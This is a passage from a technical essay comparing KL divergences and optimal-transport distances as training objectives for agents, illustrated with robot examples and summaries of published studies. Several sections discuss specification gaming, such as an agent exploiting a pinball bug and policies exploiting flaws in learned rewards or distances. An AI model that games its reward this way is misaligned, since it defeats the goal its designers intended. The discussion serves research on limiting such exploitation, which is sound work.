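Reverse KL gives the agent a clear reason to prefer the nearer place. Total variation gives no reason to prefer either place, and under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon the difference is too small to notice in a limited number of trials. These three divergences have the right optimum but give a distant agent almost no indication of where that optimum is. χ² rewards point towards the goal, but their size could make training unstable.

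A simpler test shows the disadvantage of reverse KL. The agent moves on a grid, and the goal is in a room behind a wall. After 500 updates, agents trained with either KL direction had found the way round the wall. The agent trained with forward KL then concentrated on the route to the goal, while the one trained with reverse KL kept its visits spread out. Reverse KL helped the agent search, but its optimum included unnecessary wandering.

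The evidence from the mazes is limited. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over only three training runs per setting, and they left goals with several peaks to future work. The choice between committing and hedging matters most for those goals.

Lee and colleagues used only reverse KL for state marginal matching, so their results can't be used to compare divergences. They did show that matching a target distribution over states can work on a real robot. They trained policies in simulation for a three-fingered robot hand, then ran them on the physical hand, which turned a knob further in both directions than with the rival methods. In a simulated task with a robot arm, their method found goals it hadn't been told about with a success rate 20 per cent higher than the next best method.

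Their method depended on averaging over policies saved during training. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. Without this averaging, an agent training in a small grid world alternated between rushing to one half of the grid and rushing to the other. The averaging also affects safety. If one of 50 saved policies causes an accident half the time and the rest never do, the agent causes an accident in 1 per cent of episodes, even if its latest policy is safe.

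Go and colleagues made an early comparison on language models in 2023, testing forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on 13 tasks, mostly starting from a small version of GPT-2. No divergence was best overall, but Jensen–Shannon often did best, sometimes even when they measured the result by forward KL. An agent can evidently get closer to a target by one measure when it trains on another, which suggests that Jensen–Shannon's advantage came at least partly from the path of training. The differences persisted in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kruszewski and colleagues later experimented with α-divergences and found no overall winner either.

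### Evidence on safety

All of these results concern performance, not whether the agent avoids harm. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often agents reached their goals. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing a safety constraint, because their target for the robot arm gave low probability to states where a block had fallen off the table. But their main results report how widely the arm explored, not how often the block fell. The table of fire rates above gives reason to expect that Jensen–Shannon would lead to more such accidents than reverse KL, however well it does on language tasks.

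More direct evidence for limiting the ratio comes from *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). Carey gave agents a misleading score in three simulated tasks, then checked how they did on the real score. In one task, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was scored on how far the robot leaned. In another, a pinball game, the agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned from only the top-scoring share of recordings of human play.

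In all three tasks, the agent that maximised the misleading score scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the recordings in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the pinball game and a task with a car in a valley.

Carey also notes that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how good the unmeasured part of an outcome can be. Suppose one action in a hundred has an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other 99 each do unmeasured harm of 10. The average is slightly positive, so the recordings look acceptable, but a quantilizer that leaves out the one good action loses 10 every time. Without such a limit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the better guarantee, depending on what the designer knows about the unmeasured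 part.

Only one of the three tasks, the pinball game, met this condition, but quantilizers didn't do best on it. Carey points out that the agents learned from a sample of play and only approximated the ideal quantilizer. A neural network trained on the best 1 per cent of recordings can also do things that appear in none of them, and its training doesn't enforce the cap q ≤ C·p. The results therefore support the idea of limited optimisation more than they test the cap.

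Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties that also limit large ratios, but their experiments, like Carey's, measured how much real quality an agent lost by exploiting a flawed score. A more direct test for a target over outcomes would train agents with several divergences in a maze containing a hazard with a small target probability, then count how often each agent entered the hazard.

### Outcomes as unrelated labels

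An f-divergence doesn't account for what the outcomes are or which ones resemble each other, and no choice of f fixes this problem. The formula for D_f contains only the probabilities p(x) and q(x), so relabeling the outcomes the same way in both distributions doesn't change the divergence.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to park inside a marked bay and sets a uniform target over the bay. Stopping a centimetre over the line and stopping in the middle of a busy road both have a target probability of zero. Reverse KL is infinite for a robot that does either, and the ratio cap forbids both. Total variation is 0.01 for a robot that misses the bay on 1 per cent of nights, whether it stops a centimetre over the line or in the road.

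The designer can separate the two cases by giving the near miss a higher target probability, as a target built from utilities would. But the designer must set these probabilities for every outcome, by hand or by formula, and an agent that matches the target will then sometimes miss by a centimetre. If two outcomes have the same target probability, no f-divergence can distinguish them, even if one is a scratch on the paintwork and the other is a collision.

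## Using optimal-transport distances

Optimal-transport distances take account of how far apart outcomes are, which f-divergences ignore. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the idea to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the effort depends on how much sand moves and how far. The sand represents probability. The designer chooses how far apart each pair of outcomes is, and those distances become part of the goal, alongside the target distribution.

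### Probability moved times distance moved

Let d(x, y) be the distance between outcomes x and y. A transport plan m(x, y) lists how much probability to move from x to y so that the agent's distribution, q, becomes the target, p. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the total for the cheapest plan:

W₁(q, p) = min Σ m(x, y) d(x, y).

Suppose the guard robot's warehouse is 100 metres past the gate and the stairs to the roof are 20 metres past the warehouse. The robot divides its nights between the gate, the warehouse and the roof in the proportions (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and the target is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The gate has 0.3 too much probability. Moving 0.25 to the warehouse and 0.05 to the roof gives a total of 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 120, or 31 metres, and no other plan gives a smaller total.

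W₁ stays finite even when the agent's distribution and the target have no outcomes in common, such as when a robot spends every night at one place on a road and the target is a different place on that road.

| Where the robot stays | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres before the gate | infinite | infinite | 0.693 | 552 metres |
| 100 metres before the gate | infinite | infinite | 0.693 | 152 metres |
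| At the gate | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 | 52 metres |

Only W₁ decreases when the robot moves from the first place to the second, so only W₁ gives a badly lost robot a reason to head towards the gate.

The same difference appears when an agent tries to learn varied skills. According to *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, 2021), KL-based objectives reward an agent for visiting distinct states even if those states are close together. Agents that maximised the Wasserstein distance from their starting point covered more distance in a range of Atari games.

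### A limit on expected harm

Let h(x) be the harm that outcome x does, and suppose harm changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then h(x) ≤ h(y) + L d(x, y) for every pair of outcomes, and averaging over the cheapest plan gives

E_q[h] ≤ E_p[h] + L × W₁(q, p).

If each metre between the robot and the place it should be guarding adds at most £2 a night to the expected losses from theft, a robot with a W₁ of 31 metres has expected losses at most £62 a night higher than a robot that matches the target. The designer needs to know L, here £2 per metre, but not the harm of each outcome. This limit can't be tightened without knowing more about h, because Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality guarantees that the two sides are equal for some harm function that meets the condition.

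With a suitable metric, a limit on W₁ also works for the heavy-tailed rewards where a limit on KL fails. In the earlier example, an agent raised its average reward from 2 to 202 with a negligible KL divergence. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their rewards, L is 1 and W₁ must be at least 200. But a designer who can compute this distance using losses instead of rewards already knows the loss of every outcome, and could limit the average loss directly.

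For other metrics, L is hard to find. Suppose a robot does no harm on a loading dock but 1,000 units of harm if it goes a centimetre over the edge. L is then at least 100,000 per metre, so a W₁ of 10 centimetres guarantees only that the extra harm is at most 10,000, ten times the harm of a certain fall. Hindsight Goal Generation, a training method, uses the same inequality to choose practice goals. L is unknown in practice, so the method treats it as a setting to tune, which may work well for training but gives no guarantee.

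### Choosing the distances

Suppose an agent matches its target except that a share δ of its outcomes are disasters, each at distance D from everything in the target. Then W₁ is δD, so disasters add very little to W₁ if the metric places them close to the target outcomes.

This can easily happen when the metric compares sensor readings. For example, a hospital robot that delivers tablets might compare outcomes by how different they look to a camera. The wrong white tablets look almost the same as the right ones, so the distance between delivering one and delivering the other might be only 2. On a scale that reflected harm to the patient, it might be 1,000.

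| Robot | W₁, camera distance | W₁, harm distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the wrong tablets 1% of the time | 0.02 | 10 |
| Always delivers the right tablets, but puts the tray 0.5 units out of place | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the camera distance, minimising W₁ selects the robot that sometimes poisons patients. If the target gave the wrong tablets zero probability, reverse KL would be infinite for that robot, however similar those tablets looked to the right ones.

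Optimal-transport distances make it easier to penalize a rare disaster. A disaster that happens one time in a thousand adds 0.1 nats to reverse KL only if its target probability is about 10⁻⁴⁷. It adds 0.1 to W₁ if its distance from the desired outcomes is 100. The designer can also prohibit the disaster by making that distance infinite, but if no policy can rule the disaster out, W₁ is then infinite for every policy.

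However, a large distance makes another mistake more serious. If the designer accidentally gives the wrong tablets a target probability of 0.001, a robot that never delivers them has a W₁ of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, because the transport plan has to move that probability from success to disaster. A robot that delivers them one time in a thousand scores better. Under reverse KL, never delivering them adds only about 0.001 to the divergence.

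An asymmetric distance would reduce this problem. The designer could set the distance from the wrong tablets to the right ones at 1,000, and the distance back at only 1. A distance that satisfies all the usual rules except symmetry is called a quasimetric, and the duality theorem still holds for it. Another option is unbalanced transport, which lets a plan leave some probability unmatched in exchange for a penalty. This penalty also limits how much a real disaster can add to the total, so it has to be high for probability that the agent puts in the wrong place.

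### Compromises between goals

Transport distances can also favour a useless compromise when an agent can't randomise. Suppose a robot has to stop at a single point, and the target puts half its probability at 0 metres and half at 10 metres. If the robot stops at any point x between them, W₁ is 0.5x + 0.5(10 − x) = 5.

Many methods use squared distance instead. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂², is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the square of the distance it moves. Among single points, it is smallest at the target's mean. The last column below uses the square root of distance, which is also a valid metric.

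| Where the robot stops | W₁ | W₂² | Using the square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 5 | 50 | 1.58 |
| 2 metres | 5 | 34 | 2.12 |
| 5 metres | 5 | 25 | 2.24 |
| 10 metres | 5 | 50 | 1.58 |

Minimising W₂² sends the robot to the midpoint between the two goals, as forward KL did for the car-like robot with a two-peaked target. W₁ is the same at every point on the line between the goals, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Using the square root of distance sends the robot to one of the goals, because the first metre away from a goal adds more to the objective than the tenth. It also still gives a distant robot a direction to move in.

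If the target is split 70:30 between two peaks, minimising W₁ sends the robot to the larger peak, while minimising W₂² sends it to a point 3 metres from the larger peak, towards the smaller one. But minimising W₁ can also send the robot to a place with no goal. With three equally likely goals at the corners of a triangle with 10-metre sides, W₁ is 5.77 at the centre and 6.67 at any corner, so the robot stops at the centre.

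If the robot can draw a goal at random and go there, it can match the target distribution. All these distances are then zero, so the robot has no reason to settle for the midpoint. Otherwise, the designer can penalize the midpoint more by choosing a metric that puts it farther from both goals than it physically is. But the designer then has to know in advance which compromises are useless.

### Agents that learn how far away the goal is

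When the target is a single goal state, there is only one possible transport plan, because all the probability must go to that state. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) uses this fact to train goal-reaching agents from existing recordings. With no plan to search for, W₂² is the average squared distance from the goal, and W₁ is the average distance. Minimising W₁ is therefore the same as maximising a reward equal to minus the distance.

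Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to learn that distance during training. They point out that distance on a map can mislead an agent. A wall may separate adjacent squares of a grid, and on a grid whose edges join up, opposite edges are one step apart. Their metric is the expected number of steps the agent takes from a state to the goal. It is a quasimetric because the number of steps between two states can depend on the direction of travel.

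They prove that, in environments without randomness, the policy with the lowest W₁ also maximises an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, discounted so that earlier arrivals earn more. With randomness, the two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose each step multiplies the reward by 0.9, and an agent can choose a reliable route that takes 10 steps or a risky one that takes 5 or 15 steps with equal probability. The risky route has the higher average reward, 0.40 against 0.35, but also the higher W₁, 4.58 against 4.14. Minimising W₁ therefore favours a reliable route over a risky one with the same average length, even though the risky one earns more reward on average.

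The agent doesn't know the step distances at first, so Durugkar and colleagues estimate W₁ through duality. One neural network gives each state a score. Training raises the score of the goal and lowers the scores of states the agent has visited, while penalising score differences of more than 1 between consecutive states. A second network, the policy, receives the score of each new state, minus a constant, as its reward. The scores can guide the agent before it has reached the goal.

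The first test was a 10 × 10 grid with the goal inside a room. After 100 updates, the agent had learned to go round the wall and through the doorway, while an agent rewarded only at the goal had not. Several rival exploration methods also failed, even with up to five times as many interactions with the grid. The method still worked when wind sometimes blew the agent off course and when the grid's edges were joined. On the joined grid, a version that used straight-line distance learned rewards that didn't match the real routes.

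The second test used four simulated tasks for a robot arm. Durugkar and colleagues compared their learned reward with a plain reward for success and with a reward based on the true distance to the goal. All the agents in the comparison below also learned from failed attempts by treating the place they had reached as the goal. Each method was run six times, and each run was evaluated on 100 attempts, after 2,000 training steps for the reaching task and a million for the others. The figures below are odds ratios calculated from their results, where 1 means equal odds of success.

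| Task | Learned reward against success reward | Learned reward against true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 24 | 0.007 |
| Push an object | 129 | 0.11, not significant |
| Pick up and place an object | 27 | 0.22 |
| Slide an object | 1.8 | 1.2, not significant |

The learned reward clearly beat the plain reward in three tasks. The advantage was small in the sliding task, probably because the arm hits the object once and can't affect it afterwards. Durugkar and colleagues say the learned reward did about as well as the true distance in three of the four tasks. This was true when they combined it with the success reward, but on its own it did significantly worse in two tasks. Each run took 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 18 hours for the methods that didn't learn a distance.

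The arm tests don't show that transport is better than KL. A rival method based on forward KL failed completely at first, but when Durugkar and colleagues rescaled its rewards to be always negative, it performed about as well as theirs. They suspect that the original positive rewards encouraged the arm to hover near the goal, since reaching it ended the episode and stopped the rewards.

### Targets with several outcomes

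A target with several goals does require a search for the optimal transport plan. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a robot arm that has to move an object to one position and then another. If the arm considers only the first goal, the fastest solution may be to throw the object there, which could leave it out of reach for the second. They prove that an agent acting this way may never reach a later goal, even if it pursues each goal perfectly.

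Their planner considers all the goals within its planning horizon at once. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict the states that many action sequences would lead to. For each sequence, it computes the transport distance between the goals and the whole path, including states the robot has already visited. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the smallest distance and plans again. With two goals, half the probability has to move to each, so a plan that throws the object out of reach has a large transport distance. Rupf and colleagues report that the planner avoids such short-sighted behaviour in several simulated robot environments.

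An optimal-transport distance doesn't by itself depend on the order in which the robot reaches the goals. If the robot visits the second position before the first but spends the same time at each, the distance is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues say that ignoring time can match moments from very different stages of a task, and that some methods prevent this by matching only moments that are close together in time.

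Finding a plan also takes a lot of computation. With N samples from each distribution, an exact solver takes time roughly proportional to N³, so doubling the samples makes it at least eight times slower. Most methods instead solve an approximate problem that adds a penalty of ε × KL(m‖m₀), where m₀ is the plan that ignores distance and spreads each piece of probability over the whole target. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem by repeatedly rescaling a table of N² numbers.

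Smoothing can bring back the useless midpoint. Suppose the target is split equally between the points 0 and 1, the cost is squared distance, and ε is 0.5.

| Robot | Smoothed cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to each point half the time | 0.283 | 0 |
| Always stops at the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.108 |

The smoothed plan shifts 12 per cent of the probability between the two points even when the robot already matches the target, so stopping halfway scores better. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed cost to itself. Using an ε of 0.1 would also fix this example, but the algorithm slows down as ε shrinks. According to Zhu and colleagues, many methods leave out the correction, and Rupf and colleagues' planning objective does too.

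*Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025) includes an optimal-transport distance in a method that plans a robot's path so that the time it spends in each part of an area matches a target distribution, a goal much like the patrol robot's. Less smoothing gave better coverage but took longer to compute. Optimal transport is particularly useful for irregularly shaped targets because it is sensitive to where a distribution's edges lie.

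It's unclear how often searching for a transport plan is worth the effort. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Dong, Omori and Ross (2026) on scoring recorded behaviour by its similarity to an expert's. Simple rules based on closeness to the expert performed as well as optimal transport on a broad set of tests. This suggests that much of the benefit in such tasks comes from a good measure of distance.

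### Whether the metric replaces the reward function

One view is that transport only moves the difficulty of writing a reward function into the metric. With a single goal, choosing the metric is the same as choosing a reward function, since W₁ is the average of d(x, goal). With several goals, the metric can need far more information. A thousand outcomes have a thousand rewards but 499,500 pairwise distances, so the designer needs a formula or a learned distance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that transport takes the usual trade-offs of training and "relocates them into the choice of solver and geometry".

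They also warn that a poor choice of features can distort the distances. A learned distance has the same weakness as a learned reward, because training favours policies whose outcomes the learned distance wrongly places close to the goal. If every learned distance is within 0.1 of the correct one, W₁ is also within 0.1 of its correct value. But a learned distance that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong for the few outcomes the agent finds.

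The counterargument is strongest when the agent can reach its target. In that case, a wrong metric can slow training but doesn't change the best policy, because W₁ is zero only at the target under any metric that gives different outcomes a nonzero distance. A wrong reward, however, can make the best policy harmful. The metric changes the optimum only when the target is out of reach, which is also when the choice between KL directions matters.

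Another advantage of a metric based on steps is that the agent can learn it from experience without anyone judging which outcomes are good. Rupf and colleagues learned theirs from recordings made before anyone specified a task, then used it for new sequences of goals. They chose to learn it because the true distance between goals may be "unavailable or hard to specify". Without a learned metric, a designer would have to write a new reward function for each task.

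Measuring distance in steps also captures some kinds of harm. A robot can knock a vase off a table in one step, but it may need thousands to replace the vase, or may never manage it. If the goal includes an intact vase, breaking it puts the robot very far from the goal. But if the goal includes only the robot's position, taking a short cut across a flower bed reduces W₁, even though it damages the flowers.

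The designer could add the flowers to the goal or penalise distance from a separate distribution of safe behaviour. Zhu and colleagues report that Shahrooei and Baheri tested the second option and found that agents became safer on small tasks. Zhu and colleagues add that a badly chosen safe distribution can push learning in the wrong direction. The designer could instead count each step across the flower bed as 50 steps, but choosing 50 requires the same judgement as choosing a penalty for a reward function.
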